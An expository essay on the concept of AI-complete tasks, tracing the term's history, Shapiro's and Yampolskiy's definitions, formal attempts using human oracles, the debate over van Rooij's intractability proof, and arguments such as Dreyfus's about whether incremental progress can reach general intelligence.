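# AI-complete tasks and whether incremental progress can solve them

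## What "AI-complete" means and where the term comes from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task AI-complete when they believe that solving it would amount to building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. The best-known example is understanding natural language, such as English or Hindi. Computer vision is another frequent example.

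If a task is AI-complete, no program built for that task alone can solve it. Some people have gone further and concluded that steady improvement can't solve it either. How much of this follows depends on what "AI-complete" means, and people have used the term in different ways.

### NP-completeness, the model for the term

The term imitates "NP-complete", from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is easy to check, even where it is hard to find. One example is deciding whether a set of exams can be scheduled in a fixed number of time slots so that no student has two at once. Checking a finished timetable is quick, but finding one may mean searching through an astronomical number of arrangements.

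A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be converted into it by a fast procedure, called a reduction. A procedure is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, exam timetabling is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a van can visit every town on a road map exactly once. A reduction from the van problem to timetabling would turn any road map into a list of exams and students that has a clash-free timetable exactly when the van has a route. A fast method for timetabling would therefore give a fast method for the van problem and for every other problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions of this kind to show that 21 problems were NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

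The idea that carries over to AI is that a task can be as hard as anything in its field, so that whoever solved it would have solved the rest as well. The proofs do not carry over. Karp could write his reductions down because every problem on his list had an exact definition, whereas the first people to write "AI-complete" had no exact definition of the tasks and no procedure for converting one into another. They had an analogy. (Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir in 2007, and Roman Yampolskiy in 2012, tried to put something firmer in its place.)

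### From Montalvo to the Jargon File

The term is usually credited to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who, according to Wikipedia's *Fanya Montalvo*, held a research post at MIT. The evidence is a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a conference paper in which Mallery (1988) explained that Montalvo had coined "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-completeness. The term meant that a computational problem was equivalent in difficulty to the central problem of AI, which Mallery described as "making computers as intelligent as people". He cited no publication of hers, but he also worked at MIT, in the AI laboratory and the political science department, so he may well have known the history at first hand. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* repeats the attribution but cites Wikipedia for it, so it adds little independent support.

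The term had already appeared in Erik Mueller's doctoral dissertation on daydreaming, which he finished at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 1987. Mueller and Dyer (1985) had begun to develop a computational account of the subject in *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming*. In the dissertation, Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem and explained that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the others. This is the strongest form of the analogy with NP-completeness, and it is too strong if taken literally. Chess was a problem in AI for decades. Programs now beat every human player at it, as Yampolskiy points out, but that did not solve the other problems in AI.

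Mallery used the term more narrowly. Political scientists in the 1980s already used programs to count words in speeches and newspapers and see which values a text was concerned with. The counts could not show whether the author was for or against those values, because that required understanding the sentences. Mallery wrote that understanding text is AI-complete, so "its full solution may be quite distant", but in the same passage he described a program that was making headway.

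The term passed from research papers into slang, and by 1991 it had an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry defines a problem as AI-complete when its solution presupposes a solution to the "strong AI problem", the synthesis of a human-level intelligence. Such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". The entry gives two examples, building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Both may look modular, as though a team could work on them separately from everything else, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The entry offers only these failures as evidence, with no argument that the two tasks must need human-level intelligence. The 1991 version puts the year in brackets after "so far". The 1993 version changes it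 to 1993 and a later one to 2003, with the rest of the wording almost unchanged.

The loose sense of the term, "extremely hard", has persisted. The Alignment Forum's undated wiki article *AI Complete* notes that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, not in a mathematical sense. By 2012 Yampolskiy had collected a long list of tasks that people had called AI-complete or conjectured to be so, including machine translation, working out the intended sense of an ambiguous word, dreaming, and change management for biomedical ontologies.

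### Shapiro's definition and his argument about language

Most later writers cite Stuart Shapiro's definition. It originally appeared in an article in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, which Shapiro edited and which he dates to 1991 and others to 1992. The version on his website, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, is a late-1990s revision for the fourth edition of the *Encyclopedia of Computer Science*. Yampolskiy quotes the original on four of the areas below (language, problem solving, knowledge representation and vision), and those sentences match the revision almost word for word. He does not quote it on learning or robotics, which Shapiro may have added later.

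Shapiro writes that several broad areas of AI research are AI-complete, meaning that "solving the problem of the area is equivalent to solving the entire AI problem". He identifies the entire AI problem as "producing a generally intelligent computer program". The definition therefore applies primarily to whole fields of research, not to single puzzles or tests. Shapiro adds that people in one of these fields may see themselves as attacking all of AI from a particular direction.

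Natural language comes first on his list. The goal of that field, as he describes it, is partly to understand how people learn and use their native languages and partly to write a program that uses a language as competently as a native speaker does. His argument that this is AI-complete is three sentences long:

1. People have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could do so.
2. Research on language understanding has shown that it takes encyclopedic knowledge to understand a language.
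3. Therefore a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system.

"Encyclopedic" is best read as referring to facts about the world that dictionary definitions don't contain. Every native speaker relies on a great many of these facts, without having memorised an encyclopedia. For example, someone who reads "Marta moved the picnic indoors when she saw the sky" has to know that dark clouds bring rain and that people dislike eating in it, though neither fact is in the sentence.

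Shapiro's argument draws a conclusion about intelligence from two premises about knowledge. If a program must know a vast number of things to understand English, and English can express everything people know, then a program that understands English knows a lot and could be told anything people know. It doesn't follow that the program can reason from what it knows, learn a new skill, or carry out a plan. For that, the argument needs another premise, which Shapiro does not state, that a system which understands language at a native speaker's level can also reason, learn and act.

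The gap is fairly easy to close for reasoning. The picnic sentence makes sense only to a reader who combines the facts and draws a conclusion from them, so understanding already includes some inference. Shapiro also holds that representing knowledge and reasoning with it are jointly enough for general intelligence. If he is right, a language system that does both has everything it needs. Learning is harder, because although he includes how people learn their languages in the field's goal, a finished program could in principle use English perfectly well without learning anything further. Action is harder still, because a person can understand every word of a surgeon's account of an operation and still be unable to perform it.

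That last example also counts against the premise that language can hold virtually all human knowledge. Describing how engineers in the 1980s interviewed experts to turn their knowledge into rules, Mallery observed that experts rarely if ever fully see the theory that guides their behaviour, and that important parts of it may be tacit. Clever interviewing recovered some of the missing pieces. Whether it could recover all of them is an open question, but Shapiro, in writing "could be", assumes that it could.

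Shapiro's definition of AI-completeness depends on "solving the problem of the area", but elsewhere in the article he says that language understanding, the best-known example, has no exact definition. He uses it to show why some programs are heuristics, which don't guarantee a correct answer, rather than algorithms, which always stop with one. Nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a given language, he says, so there cannot be any for programs either. This means nobody can say exactly when the problem has been solved, and two observers may agree about everything a program can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it understands English. In practice, people compare programs with native speakers or set them tests, but a test covers only a sample of what speakers can do.

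### The other five areas

Shapiro's reasons for calling the remaining areas AI-complete vary in strength. *Problem solving and search* is the study of tasks as spaces of possible solutions that a program searches for the true or best one. He calls it AI-complete because every area of AI research consists of problems to solve, so all of AI may be seen as involving problem solving and search. But this is a point about how tasks can be described. Chess programs and route planners both search a space of possible moves, and fitting the same description as the rest of AI doesn't bring them closer to general intelligence. The argument is stronger if "solving" the area means finding one method that works on any problem, but that is close to restating the goal of AI.

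*Knowledge representation and reasoning* concerns the formal languages in which a program stores what it knows. Shapiro says such a language can only be judged in use, and that it is used mostly for reasoning, which means deriving further knowledge from what is already stored. He considers representation and reasoning together both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. He gives no argument for "necessary", and an earlier page of the same article contains a reason to doubt it. There he distinguishes symbolic AI, which stores knowledge in meaningful symbols, from subsymbolic AI, which includes neural networks and whose key assumption is that intelligent behaviour does not require such symbols. If that assumption is correct, a program could be generally intelligent without a formal knowledge language.

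He writes that *learning* has always looked like the easy way to AI, since one could build a learning system and send it to school instead of building an intelligent one. The area covers every subject and every style of learning, from rote memorising to designing and analysing experiments. An "ultimate learning machine" would acquire general intelligence, which makes learning AI-complete. Such a machine would know almost nothing when first switched on and would become generally intelligent later, through schooling.

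*Vision* is the interpretation of images that fall on the retina or a camera lens. Shapiro argues that if we take "interpreting" broadly enough, general intelligence may be needed for it, and correct interpretation implies general intelligence. This argument depends almost entirely on the broad reading. Picking out the people, chairs and doors in a photograph of a hospital corridor is interpretation only in a narrow sense. A broader interpretation would include seeing that a family in the photograph has just had bad news, which takes much of the same knowledge as reading a story about them.

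*Robotics*, finally, deals with machines that move about or handle objects. Intelligent robots must solve problems and learn in order to cope with new circumstances. Shapiro has already called problem solving and learning AI-complete, so this argument is as strong as his case for those two areas. It also applies only to "intelligent" robots, not to a factory arm that makes the same weld all day and meets no new circumstances.

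Shapiro, then, applies the label to tasks in their unlimited form: a *complete* language system, the *ultimate* learning machine, and interpretation taken *broadly enough*. He makes a more qualified claim about software agents, programs that roam the internet collecting information for their users. Such an agent needs to understand natural language to the extent that it has to understand the files it finds, which depends on its task.

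### The necessity claim and the sufficiency claim

"Equivalent" packs two claims into one word. According to the necessity claim, no system can do the task at human level without general intelligence. According to the sufficiency claim, a system that does the task at human level has general intelligence, or engineers could easily turn it into one that has. (That a generally intelligent machine could do the task is true by definition, at least for tasks that people can do, and nobody disputes it.)

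The two claims are logically close. If nothing can do the task without general intelligence, then whatever does the task has it, and the sufficiency claim follows. They differ because the sufficiency claim includes the words "could easily turn it into", which allow for further work. A program that answered questions about any text as well as a native speaker, but couldn't learn a new game or carry out a plan, would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim would still hold if a few months of further work gave the program those abilities, but not if years of work failed to.

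The two claims also lead to different forecasts. Someone who accepts the necessity claim expects no full solution before general intelligence arrives. Someone who accepts only the sufficiency claim allows that the task might be solved first, but expects general intelligence soon after.

The Jargon File claims only necessity, since "presupposes" refers to what must be in place before the task can be solved. Mueller's remark that solving one problem would solve all the others is about sufficiency. A question in the Cognitive Medium essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* is also about sufficiency, since it concerns whether there is some class of problem such that solving it would enable you to build a genuinely intelligent machine. Nick Bostrom later put the claim in much the same form. Shapiro's definition asserts both necessity and sufficiency, but his sentence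 about vision is less confident about necessity. It says that general intelligence "may be needed" for interpreting images, while correct interpretation "implies" it.

### Solved tasks and restricted versions

The two claims are hard to test against tasks that once seemed to demand intelligence and that programs have since mastered, because people tend to stop counting such tasks as AI. Shapiro recalls that one of the oldest definitions of AI is the attempt to program computers to do what, until recently, only people could do. He calls the goal behind it "perpetually self-defeating", because a task leaves AI once a program can do it, and only the failures remain. His example is SAINT, a program by James Slagle that solved integration problems at the level of a first-year calculus student. It was the first program to do so, and people counted it as AI. By the 1990s, shops sold software that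 did far more than SAINT, and many people no longer thought of such software as a result of AI research. Mallery describes the same life cycle, in which a technology has an almost mystical aura in the laboratory and later becomes an ordinary tool of computer science.

This habit can lead critics to dismiss real progress by saying that the solved task never required intelligence, though sometimes they are right. Integration seemed to require intelligence, but SAINT showed that it did not require general intelligence. Before anyone has solved a task, the impression that it needs a mind is weak evidence that it does. The field's name does not settle which tasks require intelligence either. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

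Engineers seldom attempt a whole AI-complete task. They build an easier version that limits the topic, length or vocabulary, or that users don't need to be as reliable. RELATUS, the text-analysis program Mallery described, processed more than a hundred pages of written records from experimental games, but only after people had put the English into a highly restricted "literal and explicit" form. The expert systems of the same decade drew conclusions from some 300 to 15,000 hand-written rules and worked in narrow domains that had clear boundaries and changed little. They failed suddenly outside the range their programmers had foreseen, a fault that Mallery and his contemporaries called brittleness. In medicine, programs did not have to be right every time because doctors checked their diagnoses before acting on them.

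Success on a restricted version of a task is compatible with both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim, because both concern the full task at human level. But it is hard to say where a restricted version ends. A system that handles nine topics out of ten is clearly restricted, but one that handles all topics and makes a mistake in one sentence in ten thousand is harder to classify, particularly since people make mistakes too.

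### Three senses of incremental progress

"Incremental progress" is no clearer than "AI-complete", and people who disagree about whether it can solve AI-complete tasks often mean different things by it.

Incremental progress can mean adding parts to a system, one rule, skill or domain at a time. For example, a team that has built an expert system for blood infections might write several hundred new rules so that it also covers meningitis.

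Incremental progress can mean scaling, where the method stays the same but uses more data, more computing power or a larger model. For example, a company might train a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing), then train another of the same design with ten times the computing power. Nobody writes rules or picks new skills for the second model, though it may gain some new skills anyway.

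Incremental progress can also mean that measured scores rise steadily from year to year, even if the methods change. For example, the winner's error rate in a yearly speech-recognition contest might fall every time, although the winning teams have twice abandoned their old approach and started again. An argument that nobody can reach human level by adding parts to an existing system could be right about both abandoned approaches without showing how low the error rate will eventually go.

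## Attempts to define AI-completeness mathematically

In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy (2007) called the notion worthwhile even though nobody had proved any task to be AI-complete. He proposed a candidate task, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and a sentence in it is valid if it is true whatever its terms stand for. For example, "If all ravens are black and Edgar is a raven, then Edgar is black" is valid. McCarthy reasoned that a machine that could decide validity, and produce an example wherever a sentence claims that one exists, could solve any problem that people can state in this language, including problems that use set theory.

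The next day Shipman (2007), in a reply also titled *AI-completeness*, objected that the task looked AI-hard but would be AI-complete only if people can compute things that computers can't. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can decide validity for every sentence. If people can't either, McCarthy had picked something harder than any human task. An AI-complete task therefore has to be one that people can do and that is at least as hard as everything else they can do.

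### Yampolskiy's human oracle and his definitions

Yampolskiy's 2012 definitions include both limits. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers one kind of question in a single step, by unspecified means. Theorists use oracles to study what else a computer could do if it had those answers. Yampolskiy's oracle consists of people. He writes it as a programming function that takes one string of characters and returns another. The strings may hold English sentences or the binary contents of a file.

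Yampolskiy describes two versions of the oracle. HumanBest is the union of all human minds, so it can do whatever any person can do. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity, or some other combination of their answers where an average makes no sense. A computer may help the people inside the oracle read the input, for example by playing a video file they would otherwise see as ones and zeros. Yampolskiy rules out any further help because a person with a computer is more capable than a person without one.

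An *AI problem* is then any problem that the human oracle can solve. A problem C is *AI-complete* if it meets two conditions:

1. C is an AI problem.
2. A polynomial-time algorithm (one that is fast in the sense used for NP-completeness) can convert any AI problem into C.

A problem is *AI-hard* if a fast program that could call a solver for it would be able to solve some AI-complete problem. People need not be able to solve an AI-hard problem. A problem is *AI-easy* if a fast program could solve it by calling a solver for some AI problem. The name is misleading, because every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy, as the program can call a solver for that same problem. Sorting a list of numbers is AI-easy too, since a fast program can do it without a solver. *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) repeats these definitions.

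Yampolskiy's category of "AI problem" is very broad and includes adding seven and five, because people can do that. In 2010, Pedro Demasi and colleagues had proposed a narrower category, "AGI-bound", for problems that require human-level intelligence. But to classify a task as AGI-bound, someone must already know that it requires human-level intelligence, which is the necessity claim. Yampolskiy's definition avoids this circularity because anyone can check whether people can do a task.

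### The argument that the Turing test is AI-complete

Once theorists have proved that one problem is complete, they can prove that another is complete by reducing the first to it. Yampolskiy starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. People can pass the test, so it is an AI problem. To show that every problem the oracle can solve reduces to the test, he uses the problem's input as the judge's question and its output as the answer the judge expects.

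Suppose the task is to decide whether a product review is sarcastic, and suppose some program passes the Turing test. Given the review "Lovely kettle, only caught fire twice", a second program could do the following:

1. It puts a fixed question in front of the review: "Is this review sarcastic? Answer yes or no."
2. It sends the whole text to the Turing-test program as the judge's next message.
3. It reads the reply and files the review under "sarcastic" or "sincere".

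The extra work is copying the review and adding eight words, which takes polynomial time. The same method works for every question that one person can type and another can answer by typing, which completes the proof.

Yampolskiy then reduces the Turing test to other tasks. A system that answers questions as well as a person could pass the test by replying to the judge's messages one by one. For question answering to be AI-complete, he adds, the questions must be able to refer back to earlier ones. He considered question answering without such references to be within reach of the machines of the day, such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

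He treats human-level speech understanding the same way. A system with this ability could answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud to it.

Chess does not qualify as AI-complete because a position on a standard board can encode only a very short question from a judge. Chess has about 10^45 legal positions, so one position can carry about 150 bits, or roughly twenty characters of text. A larger board could hold longer questions, but the best move would also have to encode the answer, and nobody knows how to arrange that for everyday questions.

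Yampolskiy classifies programming, which he defines as turning a description in ordinary language into working code, as AI-hard. A solver could pass the Turing test by treating each of the judge's messages as an assignment to write a program that replies as an average person would. But he argues that programming is not an AI problem, because it includes assignments that people are not known to be able to complete, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test". That example would stop working once somebody wrote such a program. An assignment to write a program that decides validity in first-order logic would be a better example, because nobody can ever complete it.

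### Weaknesses in the argument

Yampolskiy's sarcasm reduction is easy because it passes the kettle review unchanged to the oracle, a Turing-test program, which must still do the whole task. Karp's reductions took effort because each one translated the structure of one problem into the terms of another, and they revealed that problems which looked unrelated were equally hard. Yampolskiy's conversion succeeds only because a judge in the Turing test may ask about anything. He has proved something close to a truism, that a machine able to answer any question as a person would could do any job that consists of answering questions. The proof gives engineers no information about how hard it would be to build the machine.

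The speech reduction is more informative, because listening is a different task from reading and text-to-speech software already exists. A company that had built a human-level speech system could use that software to turn it into a written question-answering system for very little money, which gives the sufficiency claim concrete support for this pair of tasks.

Another problem with the proof is which human the oracle represents. A program passes the Turing test if the judge can't tell it from a person. Most people would say they don't speak Finnish if asked to translate a page of it, so a program that gave the same reply could pass. Yet translating the page is an AI problem if the oracle is HumanBest, because some people do speak Finnish. The reduction would then return that reply instead of a translation, so the Turing test does not meet the second condition. One could require the program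 to match the best person at every task, but a judge would soon be able to tell it from a person, because no single person is that good at everything.

HumanAverage avoids this problem but shrinks the set of AI problems. Most people would misdiagnose a rare disease, so diagnosing one would no longer count as an AI problem. A machine could then solve an AI-complete task without having any of the abilities that take people years of training.

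Yampolskiy also sets no time limit for the oracle. Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, point out that a person with enough paper and pencils can simulate any process a computer can execute by writing out each step. With unlimited time, the human oracle can therefore do everything computers do, and Yampolskiy's ban on help from computers has no effect. With a limit of five minutes, the oracle can't prove a theorem that took a mathematician seven years. No time limit is an obvious choice, and a person's chance of success also varies between instances of the same problem. *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems* reports experiments on three standard problems, including the travelling salesperson problem, in which people did worse on the instances that are harder for computers. A definition based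 on what people can solve therefore needs a time limit and a success rate.

An earlier definition, from Luis von Ahn and colleagues in 2003, included a success rate. They wanted tests that would keep programs out of websites, and they defined an AI problem as a set of questions, the probability of each question, and the right answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer with more than a given accuracy. A program solves the problem if it reaches a stated accuracy within a stated time. The problem is hard if no current program does so and AI researchers agree that finding one would be difficult. Yampolskiy objects that this makes hardness depend on majority opinion and ignores how long people take. Both objections are fair, but because the definition refers to current programs, it does allow hardness to change from year to year.

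Finally, many tasks don't fit into an exchange of strings. The oracle can handle a photograph or a recording, because software can display or play the file, but it can't handle riding a bicycle. One could encode the movements as a string of instructions to the muscles, but people who can ride can't write that string down, and they have to react to each wobble as it comes. Such tasks fall outside Yampolskiy's set of AI problems, although Shapiro counted robotics among the AI-complete areas. A system that solves an AI-complete problem in Yampolskiy's sense could do every human task that fits into text or a file, but most definitions of general intelligence include more than that.

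Kristina Šekrst reached a related conclusion in a 2020 book chapter, *AI-Completeness*. She holds that a polynomial-time solution to AI-complete problems would not necessarily solve strong AI. The bicycle example is one reason to agree with her. Another is that "polynomial" describes only how running time grows with the size of the input, so a polynomial-time program can still take centuries to process an ordinary paragraph. She also sees the lack of research on computational complexity as the main obstacle to general intelligence. That claim is harder to accept, because the large advances since 2020 have come mostly from training bigger neural networks on more data, with little help from complexity theory.

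### Counting human work and machine work separately

Shahaf and Amir included a person in their model of computation in *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), five years before Yampolskiy's paper and for a different purpose. Their human-assisted Turing machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) that can ask a person questions. They express the work a method requires as a pair ⟨human work, machine work⟩.

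Crouser and colleagues give an example they credit to Shahaf and Amir. Suppose a grower has photographs of 1,000 apples and wants to label each one ripe or unripe. Software can measure how red each apple is, and every apple above a certain redness is ripe, but nobody knows the cut-off. The grower can tell whether an apple is ripe by looking. The software could guess a cut-off, which guarantees only two correct labels. The grower could label all the apples, which takes 1,000 judgments. A better plan is for the software to sort the apples by redness and show the grower the one in the middle. If it is ripe, all the redder ones are ripe too, and the software moves on to the middle of the remaining half. After about ten judgments, every apple has the right label.

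O(n) means that the work grows at most in proportion to n, the number of items. Labelling by hand has complexity ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, and the shared method has complexity ⟨O(log n), O(n log n)⟩. The shared method gives the software more work but cuts the grower's work to a hundredth.

For a Turing test that lasts n sentences, Shahaf and Amir give three results, which depend on what they assume about the person:

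| Assumption | Human work | Machine work |
|---|---|---|
| The person remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
| The machine must resend the whole conversation each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| The machine must resend it, and reading time counts as work | O(n²) | O(n²) |

The squares come from the machine resending all the earlier sentences each time. In a conversation of 100 sentences, it sends one sentence, then two, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050.

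These figures measure how much work a person has to do when the machine can only pass messages along, but not how hard it would be to replace that person. A fast program that passed the test unaided would reduce the human work to zero, but the table doesn't indicate whether such a program is one year away or a hundred.

Even so, this framework can represent partial success, which Yampolskiy's classes cannot. Shahaf and Amir hoped that it would make progress in AI "more measurable". The number of questions that a program still has to ask a person seems a good measure, but O notation hides most changes in it. Suppose a telephone service passes every sentence from its callers to a human agent, and after ten years of work it passes on only one in a thousand. The human work would still be O(n), because it would still grow in proportion to the length of the calls. The raw count is therefore more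 useful here than the complexity class.

Shahaf and Amir's basic oracle answers instantly and correctly. By Yampolskiy's account, they also defined oracles that need more time for longer questions, that are right only with a certain probability, or that perform better for a reward. Crouser and colleagues add that people get tired and bored, and that a person may want to ask the machine something before answering, which no oracle can do. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) develops the idea into a way of comparing systems that mix human and machine labour. The paper is about how to use people efficiently, and the model suits that purpose better than it suits forecasting AI.

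### A claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

None of the work so far sets a limit on what programs can achieve. However, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", roughly meaning that no fast method for it exists.

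They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour on demand. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. From these examples, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it, where n is the size of the situations. The margin can be tiny and may shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might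 be good enough. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, within a similar bound. The claim is very strong because the requirement is so weak that if meeting it is intractable, doing any better is too.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists already regarded as intractable. The input is a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning from any source of examples. She could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If it kept failing over many attempts, she could conclude that none did. Her method would therefore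 solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so it can't exist if that problem is intractable.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) focuses its reply on the phrase "any source of examples". Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as human behaviour, but their proof allows any source that a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of the game, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method could learn well from human examples and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction does not hold.

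To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would show that it is intractable to learn to tell whether an image is, on average, brighter or darker than mid-grey, which is trivial. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn every function that is easy to compute, which researchers have known since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing many inputs and outputs doesn't help anyone predict the next output.

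One possible way to repair the proof is to argue that human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts because people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. They would need pen and paper, and if the examples included what they wrote down, learning might become much easier. Leaving the notes out could make the problem impossible but also uninteresting. Predicting messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key is impossible, for example, but nobody thinks a machine must do it to be intelligent.

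A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no method beats any other, but on a particular problem the right bias makes a large difference. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Nobody has ruled this out, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved it.

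His objection to the proof seems decisive. Existing systems also offer some evidence on the underlying question, because the formal standard is so low. Large language models produce replies that fit the situation far more often than random strings of characters would. This can't refute a theorem about how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become larger without limit, but it suggests that human language is one of the learnable sources.

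### Which results bear on incremental progress

If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues held for human data, more data and computing power would not get a learning method to human-like behaviour in general, because the amount needed would grow faster than any available supply. The theorem would not apply to adding parts by hand, since a programmer who writes rules is not learning from samples in the theorem's sense. It has not been shown to hold for human data, so it does not currently rule out scaling either.

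Yampolskiy's definitions classify problems but do not measure partial progress. A problem is either solved or not, and a reduction carries over only complete solutions. A program that convinced judges in 99 conversations out of 100 might fail in exactly the conversations where somebody asked about sarcasm, so its success would not guarantee that it could handle product reviews. If its success rate rose from 99% to 99.9%, the problem would still count as unsolved.

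A proof that a task was AI-complete would not rule out steady improvement on it. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, yet route-planning software has improved for decades and now finds routes very close to the shortest for thousands of stops. Complexity theorists usually study how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case, whereas delivery companies need good routes on the maps they have. Similarly, people who want a document translated may just need a good translation of that document.

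Shahaf and Amir's separate count of human work is the only result here that could be used to measure steady progress, provided that one counts the actual questions. But according to a University of Illinois description of his project, Amir thought that researchers who split AI problems into elements and solved them in isolation were failing to address "the underlying core computational issue". He offered this as a reason to develop the theory, not as one of its results.

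## The argument that incremental progress cannot solve AI-complete tasks

People who say that steady improvement can't finish an AI-complete task rarely write out their reasoning. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The task needs general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not come by small steps.
3. Therefore the task will not yield to small steps.

Premise 1 is the necessity claim, and the argument does not depend on the sufficiency claim. The conclusion follows because if small steps produced a system that could do the whole task, they would have produced general intelligence, which contradicts the premise that they cannot. But the conclusion is only about the full task at human level, so it doesn't rule out steady improvement short of that.

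The argument also works only if "small steps" means the same thing throughout, and premise 2 is much more plausible under some definitions of incremental progress than under others.

### What counts as a small step

If "small steps" means adding parts, premise 2 is the claim that nobody can assemble general intelligence one rule, skill or domain at a time. This is fairly plausible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the capacity to learn would have to be part of a generally intelligent system's core design, rather than something engineers add later. He does allow that some components of narrow systems, such as planners and search algorithms, might be useful in a general one.

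If "small steps" means scaling, premise 2 is the claim that the same method, given more data and computing power, will never become generally intelligent. This is obviously true of some methods, such as a spelling checker given a bigger dictionary. But no argument covers every method, so one has to look at the evidence for each.

If "small steps" means steady measured progress, premise 2 means that ability can't rise gradually all the way to general intelligence, whatever methods people invent. That is a very strong claim, and a single series of small steps that led to general intelligence would refute it. Evolution looks like such a series, since people descend from much less intelligent animals through many small changes. Bostrom reports that David Chalmers and Hans Moravec went further and argued from evolution's success that human engineers could build human-level AI within this century.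 That forecast needs more support, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and engineers may not find a comparable route.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s to the 2010s, thought researchers kept mistaking early successes for progress towards a mind. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

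A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon gets closer with every branch. Measurements of its height would show steady progress until it reached the top of the tree, where climbing would no longer help. Dreyfus likewise argued in 2012 that limited early success is no basis for predicting that a project will succeed, because a serious, unnoticed problem may lie ahead.

He was right that a rising score doesn't guarantee success, but this doesn't establish premise 2. It doesn't show that the score will stop rising, and it gives no way to tell an approach that will stall from one that will succeed.

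Dreyfus had argued that there was an actual barrier in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He sorted intelligent activities by how far they depend on context. Programs had done well at activities where context hardly matters, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and at simple games with exact rules. Researchers who assumed that all intelligent behaviour lies on a continuum expected similar success with everyday activities, including using language. Dreyfus considered these everyday activities completely out of reach for digital computers.

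Dreyfus gave the example of betting on horses. A gambler can usually rely on the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, while one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Dreyfus thought people cope because such possibilities stay on the fringes of consciousness until they are needed.

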